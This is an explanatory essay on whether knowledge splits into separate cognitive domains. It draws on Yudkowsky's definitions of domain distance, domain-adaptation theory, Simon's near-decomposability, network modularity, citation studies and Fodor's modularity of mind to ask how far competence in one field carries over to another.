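# Cognitive domains: does knowledge divide into separable units, and what follows for AI capabilities?

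## What does it mean to call something a separate cognitive domain?

A cognitive domain is a subject matter, or a class of problems, that a mind or a machine reasons about. Examples include arithmetic, chess, Spanish grammar and engine repair. The term comes from cognitive science, and AI researchers use it when they ask whether a system that is good at one thing will also be good at another. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a robotic car in *Cognitive domain*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend). The car works in the domain of driving legally and safely in a city. The part that plots its route may work in a far more abstract domain, finding efficient paths through a network of points. Domains can therefore be of any size, and one can contain another.

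Yudkowsky gives a more demanding definition alongside Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains*, in which a domain is an "allegedly compact unit of knowledge" whose ideas interact mainly with each other and less with ideas in other domains. The word "allegedly" leaves open whether a given field meets this definition. Universities have chemistry departments, for example, but that does not show that the ideas of chemistry interact mainly with each other. If fields generally meet the definition, an AI system might be expert in one and ignorant of the next, but if they generally do not, competence in one will tend to bring competence in others.

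### Two definitions of separateness

Under Yudkowsky's simpler definition, X and Y are separate domains if someone can learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing how to reason about the other. A child can become good at arithmetic without knowing what a debit is, so arithmetic and accounting count as separate domains, even though nobody can keep accounts without adding and subtracting.

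This test is easy to pass, since almost any subject is separate in this sense from the subjects that build on it. A pair fails only if competence in either one brings competence in the other, which can happen even when neither is a prerequisite for the other. For example, someone who can add up prices in euros can add up prices in dollars, even if she has never seen a dollar. Yudkowsky's examples make it clear that he would not call these two domains separate, though a very literal reader might, because she did not need to know about dollars to add up euros.

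His other definition adds two terms: a set of domains Z, and the background knowledge W that a reasoner can already bring to any domain in Z. X is a distinct domain within Z, relative to W, if a reasoner who has W can reason well about X using ideas and methods that mostly relate to each other and not to the rest of Z.

Let Z contain accounting, marketing and contract law, and let W contain reading and arithmetic. If we take arithmetic for granted, what remains of accounting is double-entry bookkeeping, depreciation, accruals and the like. Understanding any of these helps with understanding the others, and a bookkeeper can do much of the job without knowing marketing. If we move arithmetic from W to Z, accounting itself doesn't change, but it is no longer distinct, because much of a bookkeeper's work then draws on another member of Z.

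So whether accounting is a separate domain depends on what the learner already knows. The choice of W can also make the claim trivial. If W contains everything that the fields in Z share, then what remains of each field will look compact. This problem arises with language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text, because they start any new subject with a very large W.

### Blue cars and red cars

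Yudkowsky uses blue cars and red cars as an example of two domains that almost nobody would call separate. For nearly anything someone might want to do with a blue car or predict about it, the easiest method also works on a red car. For most natural designs, the full specification of an agent that understands blue cars is extremely close to that of an agent that understands red cars. An agent that has learned only about blue cars needs little or no further learning to deal with red cars.

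Based on these observations, we could measure domain distance by how much extra learning or redesign a reasoner competent in one domain would need to become competent in another. This distance is close to zero for blue cars and red cars.

The one exception is when an engineer adds parts to the agent to stop it from reasoning well about red cars, such as a filter that blanks out anything red before the agent can study it. The agent then fails on red cars, and a tester who didn't know about the filter might conclude that the two domains are far apart. On Yudkowsky's account, the added parts increase the distance only by the work needed to untangle and delete them. A gap in performance is therefore weak evidence of distance by itself, because someone may have engineered the gap.

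The argument depends heavily on the word "natural". We can call the filter an addition only if we have an idea of what the agent would have looked like without it. This is easy with cars. Researchers disagree about harder pairs, such as designing cars and designing aeroplanes. Yudkowsky calls claims about closeness "theory-laden" because they rest on prior beliefs about how minds work, especially about how much to attribute to general intelligence.

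### Why distance depends on the learner

Any such distance is relative to some learner. In current AI research the learner is usually a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a model made of layers of interconnected nodes that learns by adjusting the connections between them. Each node, or neuron, combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns patterns from a large amount of data (a language model does so by predicting text). Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts the model to a particular task or makes it more useful in general. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare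 systems.

Machine learning theorists have formalized the dependence on the learner. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a probability distribution over inputs, together with a function that gives each input its correct label. In one of the paper's examples, a spam filter learns from the email of one group of users (the source domain) and must then work for a new user, whose email has a different distribution (the target domain). This is a much narrower notion than a field such as chemistry, but it raises the same question of how far competence carries over.

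The learner enters the theory as a set H of hypotheses, the rules that it is able to adopt. Each hypothesis h answers yes (1) or no (0) to every input x. The distance between two distributions D and D′ is then

d_H(D, D′) = 2 · sup over h in H of | Pr_D[h(x) = 1] − Pr_D′[h(x) = 1] |

The formula doubles the largest difference between the two distributions in the rate of "yes" answers from any single rule in H, so the result lies between 0 and 2. ("Sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach.)

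Under this formula, the distance between blue cars and red cars depends on what the learner perceives. If both groups have the same mixture of shapes and sizes, the distance is 0 for a learner that perceives only shape and size, because every rule it can use picks out the same fraction of each group. A learner that also perceives colour can use the rule "is it red?", which picks out all of the red cars and none of the blue ones, so the distance is 2, the maximum.

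Ben-David and colleagues use a close relative of this quantity to limit how badly a rule from the source domain can do in the target domain. Leaving aside a term for the error of estimating from a finite sample, the result is

target error ≤ source error + ½ d_HΔH + λ

Here d_HΔH is the same kind of distance, computed over the disagreements between pairs of hypotheses in H, and λ is the combined error on both domains of the best single hypothesis in H. The middle term is zero for the learner without colour vision, but it can be as large as 1 for the learner with colour vision, and the bound then guarantees nothing. This is because H may contain two rules that agree on every blue car and disagree on every red one, and experience with blue cars cannot distinguish them. However, the bound covers the worst case. A learner that prefers simple rules would probably ignore colour and do well on both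 domains, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by a natural design.

The term λ covers differences in labels, which the distance misses. *Measuring the Feasibility of Analogical Transfer using Complexity* (2022) points out that this distance and several of its refinements compare only the inputs. If one person judges a set of cars for safety and another judges the same cars for beauty, the inputs are identical, so the distance is zero. But λ is large if no single rule fits both sets of judgments. According to *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025), the number of domains a learner must see before it can cope with unseen ones depends on its set of hypotheses, H, and on how H interacts with the family of domains.

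The distance d_H is the same in both directions, so it cannot express the lopsided relation between arithmetic and accounting. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) instead measures the distance from one task to another by how hard it is to learn the second given a solution to the first. This distance tends to be shorter from a complex task to a simple one than the other way round, and a model that performs well on two tasks combined should need very little change to perform one of them alone.

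*Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, a 2018 paper on the same kind of measure, distinguishes the distance between two tasks from how easily training can move a model from one to the other, and concludes that fine-tuning can fail to reach even a nearby task. Two tasks can also be close in one model and far apart in another. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, first identifies the parts of a given model that each task relies on most. It then treats the distance from a source task to a target task as zero if the source matches the target on the parts that matter to the target, whatever else the source uses.

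### Five readings of the claim

People who call two domains separate may mean at least five different things. Applied to calculation and grammar, the readings are these:

| Reading | What it claims about calculation and grammar | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Links among ideas | The ideas of calculation connect mainly with each other and seldom with those of grammar | A map of which ideas draw on which |
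| Separate machinery | Different parts of a brain or network do the two kinds of work | Damage to one part, followed by tests of both abilities |
| Separate learning | A learner can acquire one without the other, and practice at one does little for the other | Training in one, with the other absent or held constant |
| Independent levels of performance | Skill at one says little about skill at the other | Scores on both from many people or many models |
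| Building or removing one alone | An engineer can make a system that has one and lacks the other, or delete one and keep the other | An attempt to do so |

The philosopher Jerry Fodor's proposal that the mind contains modules, for example, is mainly about machinery. None of the five implies another. Good schooling could raise scores in both calculation and grammar, making them correlate across a population even if the brain handled the two in entirely different places.

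Calculation and language are also a case where the evidence on machinery and the evidence on learning support opposite conclusions. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) examined three men with large left-hemisphere lesions and severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The men could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". On 100 spoken sentences of this type they scored 49, 32 and 38, where guessing would give about 50. Order also matters in subtraction, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers, but the same men scored 40, 35 and 37 on 40 such problems. They also coped with nested brackets, and rarely just worked from left to right.

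These cases suggest that calculation has its own mechanism, but Varley and colleagues allow for another explanation, in which language and mathematics share one mechanism for handling structure and the damage cut off only language's access to it. The three men are also not typical. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* cites extensive research indicating that a high proportion of people with aphasia may have substantial difficulties with numbers. Still, three clear cases are enough to show that an adult can lose grammar and continue to calculate.

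Growing up without a language can make it hard to learn about number. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never had access to a usable spoken or signed language and who communicated with gestures of their own. All four held jobs and handled money. When asked to match the number of items in a set, they were right 93% of the time for sets of up to three, but only 33% of the time for larger ones. Hearing Nicaraguans without schooling scored 91% on the larger sets, and deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling explains the failure. The four adults understood that a set has an exact number, which changes when someone removes an item, but they had no dependable way of finding out what that number was.

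Four people are a small sample, but later work on children also connects language with number. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports an effect in deaf and hard-of-hearing children even for small quantities, which earlier theory had treated as independent of language. "Language" means different things in the two studies of adults. The men with aphasia had lost their grammar but could still use written digits, while the Nicaraguan adults had never had a list of counting words. Learning exact number may require a counting system but very little grammar. Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children acquire mathematics, but hold that adults who have acquired it can do it without them.

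## How can one measure whether ideas form weakly connected clusters?

If the ideas in each field interact mainly with each other, a map of which ideas draw on which should contain dense clusters with few links between them. This is a claim about knowledge, so researchers can test it without examining a brain or a neural network. They need a record of how ideas connect and a way to measure how clustered those connections are. It also helps to know what weak links do, since almost every field has some links to others.

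### What weak links do

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the usual starting point, the social scientist Herbert Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are poor ones. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room reaches a nearly even temperature within hours, but the whole building takes days.

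Four rooms in a row are enough to show the arithmetic. Rooms 1 and 2 exchange heat at a rate of 1 (per degree of difference and unit of time), and so do rooms 3 and 4. Rooms 2 and 3 exchange heat at a rate of only 0.01. The temperatures of the first two rooms then follow

dT₁/dt = T₂ − T₁

dT₂/dt = (T₁ − T₂) + 0.01 (T₃ − T₂)

If we subtract the second equation from the first and leave out the small term, we find that the temperature difference between rooms 1 and 2 shrinks at a rate of twice its own size, so it falls to about 37% of its starting value in about 0.5 time units. The difference between the average temperatures of the two pairs shrinks at a rate of only 0.01 times its own size, so it takes about 100 time units to fall that far.

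Suppose the rooms start at 30, 20, 12 and 8 degrees. After 3 time units, rooms 1 and 2 are both close to 25 degrees and rooms 3 and 4 are both close to 10, much as if no heat could pass between the pairs. After 100 units the pairs are at about 20 and 15 degrees, and after 500 all four rooms are at about 17.5. Someone who ignored the weak link would predict the temperatures well for the first few time units, but would expect the pairs to stay at 25 and 10 degrees forever.

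Simon concludes that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, represent such a system as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. In the four-room example, that variable is the average temperature of a pair of rooms, so one thermometer per pair is enough after the first few time units.

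Accounting and contract law may be related in this way. A bookkeeper can close this month's books without following court rulings. Over ten years, changes in the law will alter what she has to record, but she needs to learn only the new rules, not the legal reasoning behind them. Two fields can therefore be separate for someone working in one of them today, even though each has shaped how the other developed.

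Simon argues that this structure is common in nature, even though very few conceivable systems have it, and he explains why with a story about two watchmakers. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever a phone call interrupts the work. The first builds each watch in a single run. The second builds stable units of ten parts, then combines ten of those into a larger unit, and so on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon applies the same reasoning to problem solving, where partial results that people can recognise as progress serve as the stable units. This is some reason to expect people to develop knowledge in compact parts, but it doesn't show how weak the links between those parts will be.

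In Simon's account of the economy, the price of most goods depends mainly on a few other goods. Consumption is an exception because it has strong links to most other parts of the economy, so he loosens his definition to allow for it. Arithmetic and statistics seem to be similar exceptions among fields of study. Yudkowsky's second definition moves such subjects into the background knowledge W.

The heat example is also linear, so halving the temperature difference between two rooms halves the flow of heat. *Simon on complexity* (2013) observes that non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability. In a chaotic system, for example, a tiny influence can grow until it changes the whole outcome. Similarly, researchers can import a single result from outside their field and rebuild the field around it. A count of links would then greatly understate how much that result mattered.

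### Scoring a set of clusters

Suppose that each idea is a node in a network, and that a link joins two ideas if one draws on the other. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced a score called modularity for any proposed division of a network into clusters. It is usually written as

Q = sum over clusters of [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number of links with both ends inside the cluster, and d is the total number of links at each node in the cluster, added up over all its nodes, so a link inside the cluster counts twice. L/m is the share of all links that lie inside the cluster, and (d/2m)² is the share expected if links were placed at random but every node kept its number of links.

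Two triangles joined by a single link have 7 links in all (m = 7), and each triangle has L = 3 and d = 7. Each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, so Q is 0.357. If three links join the triangles instead, one from each corner, then m and d both rise to 9. Each triangle now contributes 3/9 − (9/18)², or about 0.083, and Q falls to 0.167 because the triangles are less separate, though each is as dense as before.

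A score of 0 means the clusters contain no more links than expected by chance, and the maximum is 1. According to Newman and Girvan, networks with strong clusters usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Their algorithm repeatedly removes the link that lies on the largest number of shortest paths between nodes, until the network splits into separate groups. They tested it on friendships in an American karate club of 34 people, recorded before the club split in a dispute over fees. The algorithm divided the club into two groups, with a score of about 0.4, and these matched the club's actual split except for one person.

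High scores can also arise by chance. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied random networks, in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of a link. With 200 nodes and a probability of 2%, there are about 400 links. An arbitrary division into seven equal clusters would put about 8 links inside each. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that one can typically find a division with about 36 links inside each cluster, which gives a score of about 0.5. That is higher than the score of the two triangles with one link between them. Guimerà and colleagues conclude that researchers should always compare a network's score with that of a random network.

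A network with no natural breaks can still score high. By Guimerà and colleagues' formula, a chain of 100 nodes, each linked only to its neighbours, scores 0.8 when cut into ten equal pieces, although every cut is arbitrary. If each field of knowledge shaded gradually into the next, the links among ideas could look much like this chain. A high score would then show that distant ideas are largely unrelated, but not that domains have boundaries.

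Maximising the score can also miss clusters that are obvious to the eye. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, consider a ring of 30 clusters, each with five nodes all linked to each other, and a single link from each cluster to the next. The natural division into 30 clusters scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring clusters in pairs scores 0.888, so a program that maximises the score will merge them. The network is large enough, at 330 links, that chance would put only about 0.7 of a link between any two clusters, so the single link between neighbours counts as a sign that they belong together.

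The same two clusters would stay separate in a smaller network. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that clusters in real networks usually differ greatly in size, so many small ones may go undetected. *A Review of Stochastic Block Models and Extensions for Graph Clustering* (2019) describes several proposed remedies, including an alternative score and methods that look for clusters at several scales. In Yudkowsky's terms, the result depends on Z, the set of domains being compared. Adding distant subjects to Z can make two small fields look like one, even though the fields themselves haven't changed.

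### Splitting a theory by its vocabulary

Logic offers a stricter test than counting links. *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh, 1999) defines when a set of beliefs, or theory, splits into unrelated subjects. A theory splits if one can divide its basic terms into separate groups and derive the whole theory from axioms that each use terms from only one group. Parikh wanted this definition to explain how people revise their beliefs. For example, if he is wrong about where his children are, he should not have to reconsider his views on an election in India.

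A theory with four basic statements (p, q, r and s) and two axioms ("p implies q" and "r if and only if s") splits into a part about p and q and a part about r and s. We can check this by counting possibilities. The first axiom allows three combinations of truth and falsehood for p and q, the second allows two for r and s, and the theory allows all six ways of combining them. Knowing whether p and q are true therefore doesn't help us work out whether r and s are.

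Adding the axiom "q implies r" rules out the two combinations in which q is true and r is false, leaving four combinations. The statements p, q, r and s can all be true together or all be false together, but one can no longer combine p and q from the first case with r and s from the second. By Parikh's test the two parts are now one, and no other way of dividing the terms works either.

Parikh proves that every theory has a single finest splitting, one that divides it as far as possible, so the result does not depend on how the axioms are written. His proof covers theories with finitely many basic terms, and Kourousias and Makinson prove the infinite case in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (2007). But the splitting does depend on the choice of basic terms. Parikh imagines that his children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to the cinema together, so either both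 are home or neither is. If the basic statements are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", this belief connects them, and the theory does not split. If the basic statements are instead "they are both home or both out" and "Uma is home", the same belief concerns only the first, and the theory splits.

Splitting also treats weak links the same as strong ones. One axiom that connects two otherwise unrelated fields joins them as completely as a thousand would. If any belief may bear on any other, as Jerry Fodor argued, a person's beliefs might not split at all. Parikh's test defines complete independence exactly, but few real fields are likely to pass it, so researchers who study actual knowledge measure the strength of links.

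### Clusters in science and technology

Nobody has a full list of which ideas depend on which, so most large studies use citations. Rosvall and Bergstrom (2007), in *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure*, mapped 6,128 journals in the sciences and social sciences using 6,434,916 citations from articles published in 2004 to articles from the previous five years. They excluded citations from a journal to itself. They also excluded *Science*, *Nature* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, because journals that cover many fields would make those fields look more connected than they are.

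The method follows an imaginary reader who moves from journal to journal by picking citations at random and occasionally jumps to any journal. It then looks for the division into clusters that gives the shortest description of the reader's path. A code can reuse short names for journals in different clusters, provided the reader seldom leaves a cluster. Similarly, many American cities have a Main Street, and this rarely causes confusion because most trips stay within one city. In a demonstration with 25 nodes, reusing names reduced the description from 4.50 to 3.05 bits per step.

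The result was 88 fields of very uneven size. Molecular biology had 723 journals and took up 26% of the reader's time, while tribology, the study of friction, had seven journals and took up 0.064%. The fields also differed in how isolated they were. A reader in general medicine had a 30% chance of leaving the field at each step, compared with 12% in economics. Links within the field therefore outweighed links to other fields by about 7 to 1 in economics, but by little more than 2 to 1 in medicine. These clusters are real, but on this measure they are much less isolated than the four rooms in Simon's building, where the ratio was 100 to 1.

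Many of the links run mostly one way. Applied fields cite basic sciences heavily but receive few citations in return, as with plastic surgery and general medicine. The relation between accounting and arithmetic is similarly lopsided. Other fields connect almost entirely through intermediaries. Papers in psychology and general physics rarely cite each other, but chains of citations connect them through molecular biology and chemistry.

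The number of fields depends on which journals the map includes. When Rosvall and Bergstrom mapped the 1,431 social science journals by themselves, the ten fields from the full map became 54. Anthropology split into physical and cultural anthropology, and marketing separated from management. This is a reason not to treat 88, or any other number, as the true count of domains in science.

Patents can be used to test whether links between fields have consequences. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) analysed 1.8 million US patents with application dates from 1975 to 2004. The US patent office sorts patents into 6 broad categories, 36 subcategories and 484 classes. One year after an invention, 81% of the citations it receives come from its own category, and after ten years 75% do. The pattern of citations between fields is stable, with a correlation above 0.9 from one decade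 to the next.

Acemoglu and colleagues then used citation patterns from 1975 to 1994 to predict how many patents each field would produce from 1995 to 2004. For each field, they added up recent patents in the other fields it had tended to cite, weighted by how often it had cited them and after how many years. They left out citations within a field so that its own past patenting could not produce the result. Across the 36 subcategories, this prediction explained about 55% of the variation in patenting.

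Much of that 55% may only reflect that large fields stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for each field's usual size and for changes that affected all fields in a given year, the prediction explained 14%. In that analysis, a field predicted to produce 10% more patents than usual produced about 8.5% more. Among 353 narrower classes, the corresponding increase was only 3% to 4%. The results also depend on keeping at least some computer and communication fields in the data, so the rapid growth of computing may account for part of the effect.

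Acemoglu and colleagues find that progress in a field depends mostly on about ten other classes, with little effect from the rest. These numbers rule out a common pool on which all fields draw equally, since it would then not matter which other fields were growing. They also rule out fully separate fields, since growth elsewhere would then have no effect. The pattern resembles near-decomposability, including its long-run behavior. Most citations go to the same or closely related fields, but the minority that go to more distant ones still help predict what a field will produce years later.

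Links across fields also seem to matter for individual papers. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues studied 17.9 million papers from 15,613 journals. For every pair of references in a paper's bibliography, they recorded which two journals the references came from. To find out how often each pair of journals would occur by chance, they shuffled the citations while preserving how many each paper gave and received. A pair's score is positive if the two journals appear together more often than in the shuffled data, and negative if they appear together less often.

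Most papers combined very familiar sources. In the 1990s, fewer than 3% had a median score below zero. Uzzi and colleagues sorted papers by whether this median was in the upper half of all papers, and by whether the score at the 10th percentile, which represents a paper's most unusual pairs, was below zero. They counted a paper as a hit if its citations within eight years placed it in the top 5%.

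| Typical pairs of sources | Most unusual pairs | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | Rarer than chance | 9.11 |
| Highly conventional | Not rarer than chance | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Rarer than chance | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | Not rarer than chance | 2.05 |

The most successful papers stayed largely within a familiar cluster and added a few links outside it, a combination found in only 6.7% of papers. The study does not show that the unusual links caused the success, since able researchers might both read more widely and write better papers. But it does suggest that the rarest links between ideas can be among the most valuable, which is another reason not to dismiss weak links as noise.

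The same data cast doubt on academic disciplines as a guide to where the clusters are. Pairs of journals from different disciplines scored lower on average than pairs from the same discipline, but only 40.1% of the cross-discipline pairs were rarer than expected by chance. Journals whose topics overlap even modestly will exceed chance, because shuffling mixes citations from every subject. Still, many combinations that count as interdisciplinary are routine.

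### Do citations show that one idea depends on another?

All of these studies assume that a citation reflects a real connection between ideas. *Patent citation network analysis* reports a stronger version from the economist Manuel Trajtenberg, who takes patent citations to represent causal relationships between patents. Acemoglu and colleagues lend the assumption some support by finding that past citation patterns predict which fields grow later, which they probably would not do if citations were only a courtesy. They also found that growth in the fields a given field cites mattered more to its later growth than growth in the fields that cite it, as one would expect if knowledge flows from cited work to citing work.

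But people often rely on ideas without citing them. Mathematics is essential to all the natural sciences, yet it is not central on Rosvall and Bergstrom's map. They explain that the map covers only citations to recent articles, and that few fields depend heavily on the latest developments in pure mathematics. An engineer who uses calculus has no reason to cite anyone for it. In Yudkowsky's terms, a citation map includes what a field's researchers learned as students in W, and measures only how separate the fields are given that knowledge. Someone without that education would find the fields far more dependent on each other than the map suggests.

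Authors may also conceal what they relied on. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton used calculus to develop his laws of gravitation, but presented them in the *Principia* with conventional geometry, which his readers already accepted. Nor does a citation always show that the author relied on the cited work. An author may cite a paper to criticise it or to please a reviewer, and patent examiners add some citations to work the inventor never knew about.

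Even an accurate citation doesn't show how much of the cited field an author needs to know. A psychologist who cites a statistics paper may have worked through the proof, or may know only when to use the test and how to read the result. A citation map records both cases the same way, although the first suggests that reasoning well about psychology requires competence in statistics and the second suggests that it doesn't.

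## Is the human mind built from separate modules?

The best-known theory of how the mind is divided comes from Jerry Fodor. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argues that we have special-purpose parts, or modules, for perceiving the world and understanding language, but not for general reasoning. Others have since tried to extend the theory to reasoning, and neuroscientists have looked for modules in the brain.

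### Fodor's modules

Fodor lists nine features of modules and counts a system as a module if it has most of them to a fair degree. The examples below mostly come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025).

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles a narrow range of inputs | A system that recognises only faces |
| Mandatory operation | Nobody can switch it off at will | English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise |
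| Limited central access | Only its final result reaches consciousness | Listeners notice what a sentence means, not how they worked it out |
| Speed | It takes half a second or less | People can repeat speech about a quarter of a second behind the speaker |
| Informational encapsulation | It cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows | Some illusions persist after we learn that they are illusions |
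| Shallow outputs | Its results are simple and cheap to compute | Vision may classify an object as a dog, but not as a proton |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuitry | An area of visual cortex that detects motion |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can impair it and spare the rest | Some people lose only the ability to recognise faces |
| Characteristic development | It matures on a regular schedule | Children say single words at about 12 months and use complex grammar at about 24 |

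Encapsulation matters most to Fodor, and it helps explain several of the other features. A system that uses little information can work quickly, and one that isn't affected by what a person wants will run whether or not she wants it to. His standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines have arrowheads at their ends. The line whose arrowheads point inwards looks longer than the one whose arrowheads point outwards, even to a viewer who has measured them and knows they are equal.

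However, Western adults are more susceptible to the illusion than adults elsewhere, and some hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune. Years of visual experience in childhood may therefore shape how people see the lines, even though measuring the lines does not.

Speech perception is a harder case for Fodor. If an experimenter replaces the first sound of a word with a cough, listeners hear "wheel" in "the _eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "the _eel is on the orange", so what they hear seems to depend on what they know about axles and oranges. Defenders of encapsulation have shown that some similar findings reflect changes in judgement, not perception. For example, people who throw a heavy ball at a target judge it to be farther away than people who throw a light one, but this effect disappeared when experimenters told participants to report only how far away the target looked.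 Encapsulation is probably a matter of degree, and it is stronger in vision than in understanding speech.

### Why Fodor excludes general reasoning

Fodor argues that whatever settles our beliefs cannot be encapsulated. His model is science, where any fact a scientist knows may be relevant to any question she asks, so that "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy". In the nineteenth century, for instance, physicists who knew nothing of nuclear fusion calculated that the sun was too young for evolution to have had the time Darwin thought it needed. A biologist with an encapsulated module for thinking about species could not have considered this objection.

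We also judge beliefs by how well they fit with everything else we believe. If two hypotheses explain the same observations, we tend to prefer the one that makes our beliefs simpler overall, or that requires us to give up fewer of them. Which one that is depends on our other beliefs as well as the two hypotheses. An encapsulated system has no access to the rest of a person's beliefs, so Fodor concludes that no such system could judge beliefs this way.

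The argument relies on an analogy between science, in which thousands of people compare ideas over decades, and one person deciding what to believe. The analogy doesn't have to be perfect, because Fodor needs only the claim that ordinary reasoning draws on many subjects, which is hard to deny.

Fodor's conclusion is still compatible with separate domains of knowledge, because his argument concerns which information a reasoner can use and gives little evidence about how densely ideas are linked. Even if any fact can bear on any belief, most facts may very rarely bear on most beliefs. Botany and astronomy could be nearly decomposable, in Herbert Simon's sense, if one constrained the other only once a century.

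### Massive modularity

According to the massive modularity hypothesis, reasoning and planning consist of modules too. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that natural selection would have favoured specialised mechanisms for problems our ancestors repeatedly faced, such as finding food and choosing mates, because these mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones. Critics reply that a few general mechanisms with access to a library of specialised programs might do equally well.

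In an argument that resembles Simon's story of the watchmakers, the philosopher Peter Carruthers says that complex organisms can evolve only if natural selection can change one part without disturbing the others. But some traits do not vary independently. For example, the development of two lungs depends on the same mechanisms that make the body symmetrical. Carruthers also argues that a mind could never reach a decision if each of its parts had to search everything it knew. But a part could have access to all of that knowledge and search only some of it, just as a person can use a library without reading every book.

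The modules in these theories are much weaker than Fodor's. Carruthers allows a module to use some information from elsewhere in the mind, as long as it cannot use all of it. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, complain that critics overlook the main reason for proposing modules, which is that parts of the mind specialise in particular functions. A mechanism can be specialised without being encapsulated, so some claims from the two sides are compatible. Pietraszewski and Wertz argued in 2022 that the whole debate rests on confusing specialisation with encapsulation. Egeland replied in 2024 that a real question remains about how much of the mind consists of mechanisms that each deal with one domain.

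### The card-selection experiments

The most famous evidence for a module within reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Usually at most about one person in ten gets this right, and many choose D and 3.

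People do much better with some other rules. In a 1982 experiment by Griggs and Cox, the cards represented four drinkers, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three-quarters of participants correctly chose to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

Familiarity might explain this result, so Cosmides (1989) used a rule that none of her participants had seen before: if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. Some participants read that cassava was a prized aphrodisiac reserved for married men, and that only married men had tattoos. Others read a story in which the rule only described which men lived where cassava grew. About three-quarters of the first group chose the right cards, compared with about a quarter or fewer of the second.

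Cosmides then reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." The logically correct choice was now to check the man with a tattoo and the man who wasn't eating cassava. Most participants who had read about the aphrodisiac instead chose the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo. This choice is logically wrong, but it would catch someone taking a benefit he isn't entitled to. Cosmides concluded that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats.

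The main rival explanation, from Cheng and Holyoak (1985), is that people learn a general pattern for permissions, in which doing one thing requires meeting some condition. The pattern covers social exchange and safety rules, such as wearing rubber gloves to clean up blood. People do well on safety rules too, even though breaking one doesn't cheat anyone. Evolutionary psychologists have responded by proposing another module, for hazards.

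Another, simpler possibility is that the two groups in Cosmides's experiment were doing different tasks. Someone enforcing a law takes it for granted and looks for people who break it, whereas someone solving the original puzzle has to test whether the rule is true. In 1995 Dan Sperber, a leading defender of massive modularity, published experiments with Cara and Girotto in which more than half of participants solved certain puzzles about purely factual rules, whose wording and background story made it obvious which kind of exception mattered.

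These experiments show that how well people reason depends heavily on what they are reasoning about, but a general mechanism sensitive to context could produce the same results. Evidence from brain damage is also inconclusive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also have other social difficulties, so the proposed module does not seem to break down by itself. High-level abilities also tend to correlate across people, which suggests a shared mechanism, but separate modules that share some parts could also produce those correlations.

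### Specialisation through development

The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith accepted that adult minds have specialised parts but denied that these parts must be innate. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), she proposed that infants start with slight biases in what they attend to and how they process it, and that parts of the brain specialise gradually as the child gains experience.

Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, illustrates the difference between the two views. Adults with the syndrome usually speak much better than they handle numbers, as if they had been born with an intact language module and a faulty number module. Karmiloff-Smith and several colleagues tested toddlers with the syndrome in a 1999 study led by Sarah Paterson. The toddlers were good at noticing changes in the number of objects, but their vocabulary was as delayed as that of toddlers with Down syndrome. The adult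 pattern therefore emerged during development.

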